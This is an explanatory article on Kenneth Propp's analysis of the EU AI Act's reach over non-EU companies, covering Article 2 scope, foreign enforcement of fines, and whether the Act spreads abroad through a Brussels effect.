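# Kenneth Propp on the EU AI Act's reach beyond Europe and the Brussels effect

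## Kenneth Propp, the AI Act and the idea of a Brussels effect

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it has been in force since August 2024. Many of the companies it regulates are American, so it has raised questions from the beginning about whether an EU law can govern an AI company in California and whether other governments will copy it. Kenneth Propp, an American lawyer and former diplomat, has written about both questions since 2020. He argues that the law applies well beyond Europe and may change how American companies build their products, but that the US government will not adopt its structure.

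### Propp's career and writings

Propp came to the subject as a State Department lawyer, negotiating several US-EU agreements on transferring data, including airline passenger records and financial transactions, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, where he is now a senior fellow. From 2011 to 2015 he was legal counselor at the US Mission to the EU in Brussels, where he led the mission's dealings with the EU on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), then under negotiation. This privacy law later became the standard example of European rules spreading abroad. From 2016 to 2018 he directed trade policy at BSA | The Software Alliance, an association of major software companies. He is now also a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and teaches EU law at Georgetown. He consults for technology companies on transatlantic digital and privacy law, according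 to Georgetown Law.

Propp's view of the AI Act's reach is spread across seven shorter texts, and he appears never to have set it out in one long work. With Mark MacCarthy, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, he wrote three articles for Lawfare, a website on law and national security: *The EU's White Paper on AI* (2020), *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules* (2021) and *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (2025). With Frances Burwell of the Atlantic Council he wrote two reports, *Digital sovereignty in practice* (2022) and *Digital sovereignty* (2026). He wrote *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) alone, and he contributed a few paragraphs to *Experts react*, a collection in which Burwell, Brookie and colleagues at the council commented on the political deal over the AI Act.

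| Date | Text | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | MacCarthy and Propp, on the Commission's White Paper | The EU plans to use access to its market as a lever; companies may find it easier to build to EU rules everywhere |
| April 2021 | MacCarthy and Propp, on the draft AI Act | The draft could cover companies with no market presence in the EU; the US will not copy its structure |
| November 2022 | Burwell and Propp, on digital sovereignty | The EU wants both its own technology and a hand in setting global norms |
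| December 2023 | Propp, in Burwell and colleagues | The compromise on police use of AI is bound to affect the American debate |
| December 2025 | MacCarthy and Propp, on the proposed omnibus | The planned changes to the Act are minor, and European worries explain them better than American pressure does |
| February 2026 | Burwell and Propp, on digital sovereignty | The term still has no clear definition; the AI Act belongs to a wider EU system for governing the online world |
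| June 2026 | Propp, on the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act | New conditions for public cloud contracts would put American providers in conflict with US law |

Five of the seven have a co-author, so an argument can rarely be attributed to Propp alone. Most of his writing about foreign AI companies is in the 2020 and 2021 articles, which deal with a policy paper and a first draft of the Act. His 2023 comment, on facial recognition by the police, came before the EU had released a final text. None of the seven is a close reading of the Act the EU adopted in 2024, and some of what he wrote needs checking against that law.

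### What the Act requires

The core of the Act comes from European product safety law, as the law professors Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*. The EU regulates AI systems somewhat like lifts or medical devices. The provider must show that a system meets certain requirements before selling it. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. Authorities then watch the market for products that turn out to be dangerous. How much the provider must do depends on what the system is for.

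The AI Act bans a few uses outright, including social scoring, manipulation that causes people serious harm, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. In 2026 the EU also banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider can break these newer bans even without intending to, if its system foreseeably and reproducibly produces such images and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

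High-risk systems, the tier below the banned uses, are the Act's main focus. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and several other fields, or because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. Before sale, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets these requirements. For listed uses, the provider does this check itself, except that biometric systems may need an independent body to do it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system professionally, have lighter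 duties.

The requirements are general, so technical standards written by private European standards bodies must define, for example, "suitable accuracy" for a CV-ranking program. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton" because its outer structure is hard law but much of the substance is left to the standards. The high-risk rules have been delayed in large part because the standards were late.

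Transparency duties apply more widely. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must label deepfakes.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Lawmakers added these rules during the negotiations, and the draft that MacCarthy and Propp analysed in 2021 had no comparable rules. Their 2025 article groups chatbots with the high-risk uses, but under the Act a chatbot is high-risk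 only when its provider intends it for a use such as screening job applicants.

Each member state's market surveillance authorities deal with most AI systems, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. The 2026 amendment also gave that office sole charge of AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions, for example for regulated products and for the courts. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT on its own models, therefore answers mainly to the Commission, while a firm that builds hiring software on another company's model answers to national authorities. Fines run up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for breaking a ban and up to 3 percent for most other breaches.

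### The calendar in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and the EU has changed the dates of some of them through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses were due to start. The dates below come from the omnibus, except the one for general-purpose models, which the original Act set and the omnibus did not change.

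| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and the definitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; the marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses |
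| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The bans, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models already bind companies, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet. These requirements are delayed by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, for which Skadden's *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules* (2025) gives an original date of 2 August 2027. MacCarthy and Propp gave a delay of 24 months for regulated products, apparently because they counted from August 2026 for both groups.

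Their article describes the Commission's proposal of November 2025, which differs from the final law in several ways. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start earlier if the technical standards were ready, but the final law fixes the dates. The Commission also wanted to let companies skip registration for systems they judge harmless, even if those systems fall under a listed use. Parliament and the member states kept the registration requirement and shortened the form. They also kept a weaker version of companies' duty to support AI literacy among their staff, a task the Commission had wanted to give to governments.

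Even after the high-risk requirements take effect, a provider can keep selling a system without meeting them if it lawfully put that same type and model on the EU market before the relevant date and the design does not change significantly. A California company that launches a hiring tool in Europe in November 2027 could keep selling that version in 2029. It is hard to say how much this exemption helps software vendors, because they revise their products constantly and a significant design change ends it.

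### Bradford's Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad because of the EU's market, without needing a treaty or a vote in a foreign parliament. She described the mechanism in a 2020 commentary that Columbia Business School republished. The EU is one of the largest consumer markets in the world, so most multinational companies accept its rules as "the price of admission". Many then apply the same rules everywhere they operate, because running one compliance system costs less than running several.

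In what lawyers call the de facto Brussels effect, companies choose to follow EU rules worldwide. In the de jure effect, other governments write similar rules into their own law. Bradford described both, without the labels, in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), where she gave the GDPR as her example and wrote that the same "could at least partly hold" for AI. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because a company that already bears the cost of European rules has a reason to ask its own government to impose them on its domestic competitors. But a legislature can also copy a European law that no local company follows, because adapting a finished text is easier than drafting a new one.

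In her 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford argues that an EU rule has the de facto effect only if five conditions all hold.

The market must be large enough that companies will not give it up. The regulator must also be able to write detailed rules and enforce them, since companies will not change their conduct for a weak regulator even if the market is big. Finally, the rules must be strict. A company that sells in several countries can comply in all of them by meeting the strictest standard, so a lax European rule would have no effect abroad.

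The fourth condition is that the target of the rule cannot move away, which Bradford calls inelasticity. A bank can shift a trade from Paris to New York to escape a tax, but an AI company cannot move a job applicant out of Lyon, so it must comply with a rule that protects that applicant or stop serving employers there. The last condition is that production is costly to split by market, which she calls non-divisibility. If a company can cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else, it will probably do so.

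*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an early attempt to apply this scheme to AI, found several of the conditions promising. It expected the EU's AI rules to be especially stringent and rated the EU's regulatory capacity as high. It also treated inelasticity a little differently from Bradford, as whether customers keep buying a product after compliance raises its price, and thought that they would for some AI products. The judgment about capacity looks less safe now. The EU's stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules include delays in producing standards and in establishing national authorities, both of which are failures of capacity.

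The condition about splitting production is probably the hardest to judge for AI, because the answer depends on the duty. Suppose the California company has to test its hiring tool for bias and retrain the model on better data. It would have little reason to keep the worse model for American customers. But if it has to register the tool in an EU database, it can do that for Europe alone.

MacCarthy and Propp described the de facto Brussels effect from the start, though they did not use Bradford's term. In their March 2020 article, they noted that the planned requirements would apply to products used in the EU wherever those products came from. They added that companies "may find it easier to standardize their AI products" to the stricter European rules than to vary them by country. A lawyer can check the first claim, that the law covers a California company's sales in Europe, in the text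 of the law. The second, the de facto Brussels effect, is a prediction about what that company will choose to do for its customers in Ohio.

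## How the AI Act binds companies outside the EU

The Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed applying EU law to foreign companies that made sales in the EU. MacCarthy and Propp reported that foreign developers would need the same conformity assessment as European ones. If a system failed because of its training data, they might have to retrain it inside the EU. The Commission left the retraining idea out of its draft law a year later.

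The 2021 draft also covered foreign providers and users "where the output produced by the system is used in the Union", which MacCarthy and Propp called an "effects" test. They saw that it could apply to companies with no market presence in the EU. An American firm that ran an AI system on its own servers and never offered it to European customers could still come under the law if somebody in Europe used the results.

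Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats such duties as separate from the de facto Brussels effect, since companies have no choice about them.

### Who falls under Article 2

Lawmakers kept the output test in the final Act, and the 2026 omnibus did not change it, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 2(1) now has seven clauses, of which the 2021 draft had only the first three.

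| Clause | Who falls under the Act | What ties them to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers of AI systems or general-purpose models, wherever they are based | They put the system or model on the EU market, or the system into service there |
| (b) | Deployers | They are established or located in the EU |
| (c) | Providers and deployers of AI systems, based outside the EU | Someone uses the system's output in the EU |
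| (d) | Importers and distributors | They bring a system to the EU market or supply it there |
| (e) | Product manufacturers | They sell an AI system with their product under their own name |
| (f) | Authorised representatives | They act in the EU for a foreign provider |
| (g) | Affected people | They are located in the EU |

Most American software companies with European customers fall under clause (a) of Article 2. This includes companies that offer free chatbots, because giving a product away counts as supplying it. Article 2 sets the scope of the whole Act, including the transparency duties that took effect in August 2026. Rossi (2026) writes in *EU-AI Act Enforcement Set to Reach Beyond Europe* that those duties apply to any company whose systems or outputs reach EU users.

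MacCarthy and Propp singled out clause (c). *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the clause is meant to stop companies from getting around the Act and to protect people in the EU. Without it, a European company could send a risky task to a contractor abroad and take back only the results. Recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives the same reason but describes a narrower test. It refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, while the article does not mention intention.

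The difference between the article and the recital matters when a system's output reaches the EU without the vendor intending it. Suppose a vendor in Ohio sells a hiring tool to an employer in Chicago, and a manager there forwards some of the scores to the company's Frankfurt office. The vendor is now under the Act according to the article's wording, but probably not according to the recital's, because it never meant the scores to go to Germany. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but EU courts interpret a law in light of its stated purpose, which is why Kaminski and Selbst call recitals "vitally important." A court would probably give some weight to the vendor's intention, though it is hard to say how much.

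The name "effects test" is also slightly misleading, because a true effects test would cover some cases that clause (c) does not. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It* gives the example of an AI system that controls the temperature in a server farm outside Europe. If the system fails, European users may lose a critical service, but clause (c) does not apply because the system's output is used where the servers are.

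It reaches further in another respect. Kastlová (2024) writes in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, commissioned by the EU's board of data protection authorities, that international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad because of its effects at home only if those effects are substantial. She doubts that the GDPR meets this condition. Clause (c) has no such threshold either, and one score used by one German employer seems to be enough for it to apply.

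The test does not depend on citizenship or on where the data comes from. A citizenship test would cover a German citizen in Chicago and leave out a Brazilian who lives in Lyon. MacCarthy and Propp were therefore mistaken when they wrote in their 2021 article that the test could apply to companies that use AI "to process data about EU citizens". The mistake is common. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes the rule as covering systems with results "on EU citizens", and *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, includes companies that process data from the EU.

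The Act exempts some foreign users. It does not apply to a system kept off the EU market if its output is used in the EU only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under law enforcement agreements with the EU, provided they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights.

### A hiring tool from Ohio

An Ohio firm with no office in the EU might score job applicants for an employer in Germany. If the employer logs in and runs the tool, the firm has supplied an AI system in the EU and falls under clause (a). If the firm runs the tool in Ohio and sends back a ranked list, it falls under clause (c). The law firm Freshfields reaches the same result for a recruiter in Asia that analyses candidates with AI and sends a report to an EU customer. The Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the Ohio firm will have to meet the full set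 of high-risk duties from December 2027.

If a Chicago employer uses the same tool to score a German citizen who lives in Chicago, the Act does not cover that use because the output stays in Chicago.

A harder case is a Chicago employer that uses AI to score an applicant living in Munich for a remote job. The manager who reads the score is in Chicago, which suggests that the output is used there, so the wording of clause (c) seems to exclude the employer. But the recital's aim is to protect people located in the EU, including this applicant, so the clause's purpose seems to favour applying the Act.

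The GDPR would treat these cases differently. Under its Article 3(2), it applies to a company outside the EU that handles the personal data of people in the EU, if the company offers them goods or services or monitors their behaviour there. The AI Act can apply even when no personal data is involved or the person affected is outside the EU. An AI system that controls part of a German power grid from abroad may use no personal data, and the German employer's applicant may live in Ohio.

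The GDPR can also apply where the AI Act does not. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, built its database by collecting photographs from the internet, including photographs of Europeans, and European authorities have fined it under the GDPR. The AI Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. But if Clearview sold only to American police forces, the ban would not apply, even though its database includes Europeans, because the company would not be supplying a system in the EU or producing output for use there.

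If the Ohio firm has a worldwide turnover of 2 billion euros, the maximum fines are as follows.

| Breach | Maximum share of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | 3% | €60 million |
| AI Act, banned uses | 7% | €140 million |
| 2021 draft, banned uses or training data rules | 6% | €120 million |
| GDPR, most serious breaches | 4% | €80 million |

Each law also sets a fixed amount that applies when it is higher than the percentage, but at this turnover the percentage is always higher. The 2021 draft set the same maximum fine for poor training data as for banned uses. Lawmakers later separated the two, which cut the Ohio firm's maximum fine from 120 million to 60 million euros for poor data and raised it to 140 million for a banned use.

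### What changed for the large American developers

MacCarthy and Propp wrote in 2021 that Big Tech came out of the draft "virtually unscathed" because it did not treat the algorithms behind social media, search, online shopping and app stores as high-risk. This was a fair reading, and they expected lawmakers to return to the gaps they had listed. But they did not foresee the change that mattered most for American companies, which was the addition of rules for general-purpose AI models in Articles 53 to 55.

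Some of these rules affect what a developer does in its own country. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it by trying to make it misbehave, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, which for an American developer may well be a data centre in Texas.

The link to the EU is narrower for models than for systems. Clause (c) mentions only AI systems, so a model comes under the Act when its provider places it on the EU market. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before that point. A laboratory in California that trains a very powerful model and uses it only for internal research generally has no duties under Articles 53 to 55.

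A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative established in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must also appoint a representative, so the Ohio firm would need one to sell its tool in Germany.

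Copyright is the most disputed part of the Act's reach over models. Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders refuse the use of their works for commercial data mining. Copyright is normally territorial, so American law governs copying in Texas. Under Recital 106, however, every provider on the EU market should meet this duty wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage from weaker rules abroad.

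*All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that Article 53 does not mention this reach and that a recital has less legal force than an article. Quintais (2024), in *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, considers the recital one of the most controversial points in the field. Defenders can answer that the EU is only setting a condition for entering its market, as it does when it asks how a foreign factory made a medical device. But a developer cannot easily retrain a large model for one market, so in practice the condition would govern the copying in Texas. The text does not settle the matter, and Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, still found much legal uncertainty a year after lawmakers adopted the Act.

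The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer and fine it for false or incomplete answers. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model and request access to it through an API (the interface other software uses to run the model) or to its source code. Its experts can therefore test a Californian model from Brussels. If the developer still fails to comply, the Commission can order it to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

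Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and the member states' AI board approved on 1 August 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the Commission's list of signatories that month. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not accept the code's commitments on copyright. Meta refused to sign, but it still has the same legal duties as Google under the Act and must prove by other means that it meets them.

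### Collecting a fine abroad

The Ohio firm has no office, staff or bank account in the EU. If a German authority fined it 60 million euros in 2028 and it did not pay, the authority would have to ask an American court to enforce the fine, and the court would very probably refuse.

Kastlová studied this problem for GDPR fines, using the example of a 525,000-euro fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Locatefamily.com, a US-based company, for failing to appoint a representative in the EU. American courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments for taxes, fines or other penalties. No treaty requires them to make an exception for data protection, and Kastlová found no precedent for one. European officials also cannot investigate in the United States without American consent. These obstacles are not specific to privacy law, so they should also apply to fines under the AI Act.

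She suggests some ways around the problem, but they look less effective for the AI Act. Under the GDPR, people can sue for compensation themselves, and an American court is more likely to enforce compensation than a fine. The AI Act gives individuals no right of redress, as Kaminski and Selbst note. A European privacy regulator can also ask the US Federal Trade Commission for help. The commission has signed memoranda with the Dutch and Irish data protection authorities, but the memoranda are voluntary and cover only conduct that is illegal in both countries. Much of what the AI Act requires, such as a conformity assessment for a hiring tool, has no counterpart in US federal law.

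Clearview is the obvious precedent. Its European fines come to about 100 million euros, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. The privacy group noyb said the company has no EU establishment and has not paid the fines, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers.

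Criminal prosecution has a practical advantage, because the United States and EU countries have binding treaties on legal assistance in criminal cases but none for administrative fines. It also puts the managers at personal risk, especially if they travel to Europe. Prosecution may also become possible under the AI Act, since the recitals to the European Union's 2026 omnibus accept that member states may impose criminal penalties for the banned uses. It seems much less likely for breaches of the ordinary duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping proper documentation.

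Michał Czerniawski, a researcher who specialises in enforcing EU digital law abroad, argues in *Towards the Effective Extraterritorial Enforcement of the AI Act* (2024) that lawmakers ignored the problem of enforcing the Act outside the EU. Like the GDPR, the Act applies based on where a product or service ends up. He credits lawmakers with creating the AI Office, which should make enforcement more uniform inside the EU. In Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025), he calls regulatory reach "meaningless without enforceability". When two countries' laws conflict, he expects a company to obey the one that is more credibly enforced.

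The companies that matter most, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, have subsidiaries, staff and money in the EU. Authorities can seize their assets there under local law, so "meaningless" is too strong for these companies, and Kastlová's study deliberately leaves them out for the same reason. Regulators also fine them regularly. European data protection authorities imposed about 1.2 billion euros in GDPR fines in the year to January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, again ranked first. *Digital Sovereignty as De Facto Tariff?* (Chmura, 2025) reports that the Commission fined Apple, Meta, Google and X in 2025 under other EU laws.

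Even then, fines are harder to collect than to impose. TechRadar's *GDPR fines are almost never paid, will the AI Act be different?* put the share of GDPR fines collected at 1 percent. Long appeals may explain part of the low figure, and a fine under appeal is still a serious liability for a company that intends to stay in Europe.

Authorities can also enforce the Act without collecting money. If an AI system presents a risk and breaks the rules, a national authority can give the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw it, and can then ban it from the national market. If no other authority or the Commission objects within three months, the other member states must restrict it too. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* adds that authorities can order intermediaries, which would include online marketplaces, to stop offering a product. According to the same study, authorities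 were unlikely to have enough staff to use these powers, since the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra people.

A ban works against a company with European sales to lose, including an Ohio firm that sells its tool to German employers. It does little against a firm that keeps the tool in Ohio and sends only scores, because there is no product on the German market to withdraw. Clause (c) was written for this situation, but the authority's best option is probably to pursue the German employer, which has assets in Germany and must comply with the GDPR and discrimination law however it obtains its scores.

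## Whether the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did

Propp has never predicted that the AI Act would become the world standard. He and his co-authors have made narrower claims, and their firmest is about the GDPR.

In 2020 Propp and MacCarthy wrote only that companies "may" find it easier to standardise on the EU's rules. A year later, after the Commission published its draft, they wrote that whether it became the dominant set of rules, in competition with the United States and China, was "far from the whole story". They expected the draft to be valuable abroad either way, because it made "concrete choices on difficult policy issues". For instance, a government deciding which uses of AI are risky could start from the EU's list and ignore the rest of the draft.

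In 2022 Burwell and Propp wrote that the GDPR had already become "the de facto international standard for handling personal data", which major companies observe and other governments adopt. But they doubted that this approach would serve the EU well in the long run, because it forces other countries to follow EU rules on their own territory or lose access to the EU market. They argued that if other powers did the same, the digital world would split into blocs.

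Propp made his most definite prediction about the Act's influence in December 2023. In a comment in Burwell and colleagues, he said the compromise on police use of facial recognition was "bound to have an impact on the US debate", just as the GDPR had. He did not predict an effect on legislation, and in the same comment he saw "no realistic prospect of federal action".

Bradford was bolder in her 2023 book *Digital Empires*, suggesting that AI "may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect" (quoted in Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

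### Whether companies will apply the Act everywhere

Propp's 2020 remark depends on Bradford's condition that a separate version for Europe would cost too much. Alex Engler's 2022 Brookings forecast, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, based on the draft law, shows how one product can meet this condition while another that does nearly the same job does not.

LinkedIn uses algorithms to place job advertisements and recommend candidates to recruiters. These algorithms learn from the whole network of users, so LinkedIn cannot easily separate a European model from an American one. If it has to document, test or change them for the EU, it will probably do so for everyone. Its owner, Microsoft, would then have a reason to oppose laws elsewhere that conflict with the Act.

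The other is software that a contractor builds to screen CVs for a multinational employer. The contractor makes many models, for different jobs, languages and regions, so it can apply the Act's requirements only to the European ones. Engler thought the contractor might keep logs for all of them, since extending logging takes little work once the code is written. But human oversight, quality management and careful data cleaning cost money for every model, and many companies may not pay for them where no regulator will check.

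The hiring example is now partly out of date, because a vendor can build its tool on a large language model that another company trained. That model may well be the same in Munich and Chicago, which makes the underlying technology harder to split between markets. But the high-risk duties fall on the provider of the finished tool, who can still decide for each client how much to document and whether to build in a human check. So Engler's forecast probably still holds for most of those duties.

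In the Brookings analysis, Engler expected a clearer worldwide effect for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because a manufacturer saves money by running one production line. But he did not expect the EU to write those rules alone, because European standards bodies work closely with international ones, which foreign manufacturers and governments also influence. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot should spread widely on websites, since adding a line of text is easier than building a separate chatbot for Europeans. Phone apps are more likely to differ between countries, because many companies already publish a version for each one. Engler considered these notices one of the Act's more visible effects, but a fairly minor one.

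Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, who wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, also forecast a partial effect. In their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they tentatively conclude that both forms of the Brussels effect are likely for parts of the law. They expect large US technology companies with high-risk systems to follow the rules abroad most often.

Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) went further, predicting that large American companies would stay in the EU market and generally comply with the Act even when operating in the United States. The paper covers general-purpose models, for which this prediction is most plausible because a developer that tests a model for systemic risk before selling it in Europe has usually tested the same model its American customers use.

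Companies can also release a product late in Europe, or with fewer features. In an opinion paper, the FII Institute (2026) reports that the largest provider of open-source models held back EU releases in 2024 and 2025. It also cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60 percent of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and a third had removed features to comply. This is weak evidence about the AI Act itself, because most of its duties did not yet apply in those years and the paper discusses the Act together with the EU's other digital laws. But it does suggest that many companies can treat Europe as a separate market.

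### What company disclosures show

In 2026, *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, gave supporters of the Brussels effect new evidence by reporting that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU.

The data come from a project that the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Its report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), describes a sample of 2,972 companies, chosen to favour large ones and sectors where AI poses more risk to workers. The project used a language model to extract answers from the companies' annual reports, governance pages and other public documents, and recorded only answers that a document gave explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 percent of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries.

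"Nearly half" is a share of a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those named the Act. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, adds that 47 percent of the companies naming the Act are outside the EU, and that 35 percent of those non-EU companies are American.

| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
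| Whole sample | 2,972 |
| Follow any formal AI framework | about 386 |
| Name the AI Act | about 205 |
| Name the Act and are based outside the EU | about 96 |
| Name the Act and are based in the United States | about 34 |

The sample also contains far more companies outside the EU than inside it, with 676 from Europe excluding the UK and 2,296 from the rest of the world. On these figures, at least 16 percent of the EU companies name the Act, compared with about 4 percent of the others. Hajdari quotes the foundation's conclusion that the effect "is not yet broad-based".

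Still, companies name the Act much more often than rival frameworks. Among companies that follow a formal framework, only 12 percent named the voluntary one from NIST, the US government's standards institute. One in five American IT companies in the sample cites the Act, a large share for a law whose main requirements had not yet taken effect.

A mention in an annual report shows that a company thinks the Act matters enough to tell investors about it, but not that the company applies the Act to customers outside Europe. Hajdari opens by saying that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but an American company with European customers must comply for those customers, and may be citing the Act for that reason alone. To find a Brussels effect, one would have to know whether the company gives an applicant in Ohio the same protection as an applicant in Lyon.

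A mention is also poor evidence of compliance. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 12.4 percent of all companies in the sample reported a policy of human oversight for AI, and 2.7 percent reported a formal register of their models. Even developers with a clear legal duty to publish a summary of their training data have done less than the Act requires. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, some had published only a paragraph or two. The Commission could not yet fine them.

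### Which governments have copied the Act

The GDPR inspired California's 2018 privacy law and Brazil's 2020 data protection law, as Crum notes, and many other governments followed. They had a practical incentive, because the EU lets personal data flow more freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate. The AI Act gives governments much less incentive to copy it, because a Brazilian vendor that sells in Europe must meet the same duties whether or not Brazil passes a similar law, unless the EU agrees to recognise Brazilian checks.

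Few countries have imitated the AI Act so far. In 2025 CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks and that Peru had already passed laws resembling the EU's.

| Country | What it has done | Resemblance to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024; enforcement began in 2026 | Similar language on risk and transparency, but no bans and no heavy checks before sale |
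| Brazil | The Senate approved a bill in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house | Sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk |
| Canada | The government proposed a bill in 2022, which lapsed in January 2025 | A similar risk-based approach |
| Peru | Had two AI laws and seventeen bills by 2025 | Follows the EU's blueprint, with weak oversight |
| Norway | Is incorporating the Act into its own law | The same rules |

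Norway belongs to the EU's single market by treaty and takes on much of EU law, so it is not really evidence of a Brussels effect. Canada's bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended, although CEPA still described it as pending.

South Korea is the most informative case because it has a finished national law. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 21,000 euros, compared with the 60 million euros the Ohio firm could face under the AI Act. South Korea seems to have adopted some of the EU's vocabulary but left out most of its compliance and enforcement rules.

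Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, notes that people sometimes say the EU influenced South Korea's AI law and a Japanese bill, but he leaves open whether it did, because both avoid the Act's stricter requirements. He sees firmer signs of EU influence in Brazil's bill and in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which American lawyers have linked to the EU's approach. He expects the Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR. Other governments, including the UK, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand, have chosen lighter rules. Switzerland is amending its existing laws instead of writing a version of the Act.

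### Why the Act is harder to copy than the GDPR

The Act's design is part of the explanation. Kaminski and Selbst write that it sits on top of "a mountain of existing EU law and institutional structure" and is "not well-designed to be exported". A country that copied the articles on high-risk systems would also need standards bodies to fill in the details and authorities able to inspect the systems. Almada adds that many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to do this even if they want to.

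Almada and his co-author Anca Radu raise a different objection, about the values the Act is supposed to spread. The EU has limited powers to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act largely as product safety law. That approach suits a machine that might injure somebody, because engineers can estimate how likely and how serious the injury is. It suits a hiring tool less well, because the harm may be thousands of slightly unfair decisions that nobody notices one by one. As Crum summarises their argument, a country that copied the Act would also copy its weak protection of rights.

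Almada and Radu worry about what happens if the Act spreads, and they do not claim that it won't. But their argument gives other countries a reason not to copy it, because most national parliaments can legislate on rights directly. It also weakens the case that the Act will spread through companies, because complying with the Act will not be enough in a country that passes a stronger law on rights.

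Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, puts more weight on politics. Many governments now want their own AI companies and language models trained on their own languages. The earlier EU laws regulated digital services that a few American firms dominated. A government that hopes to build a national AI industry has more to lose from adopting strict rules early.

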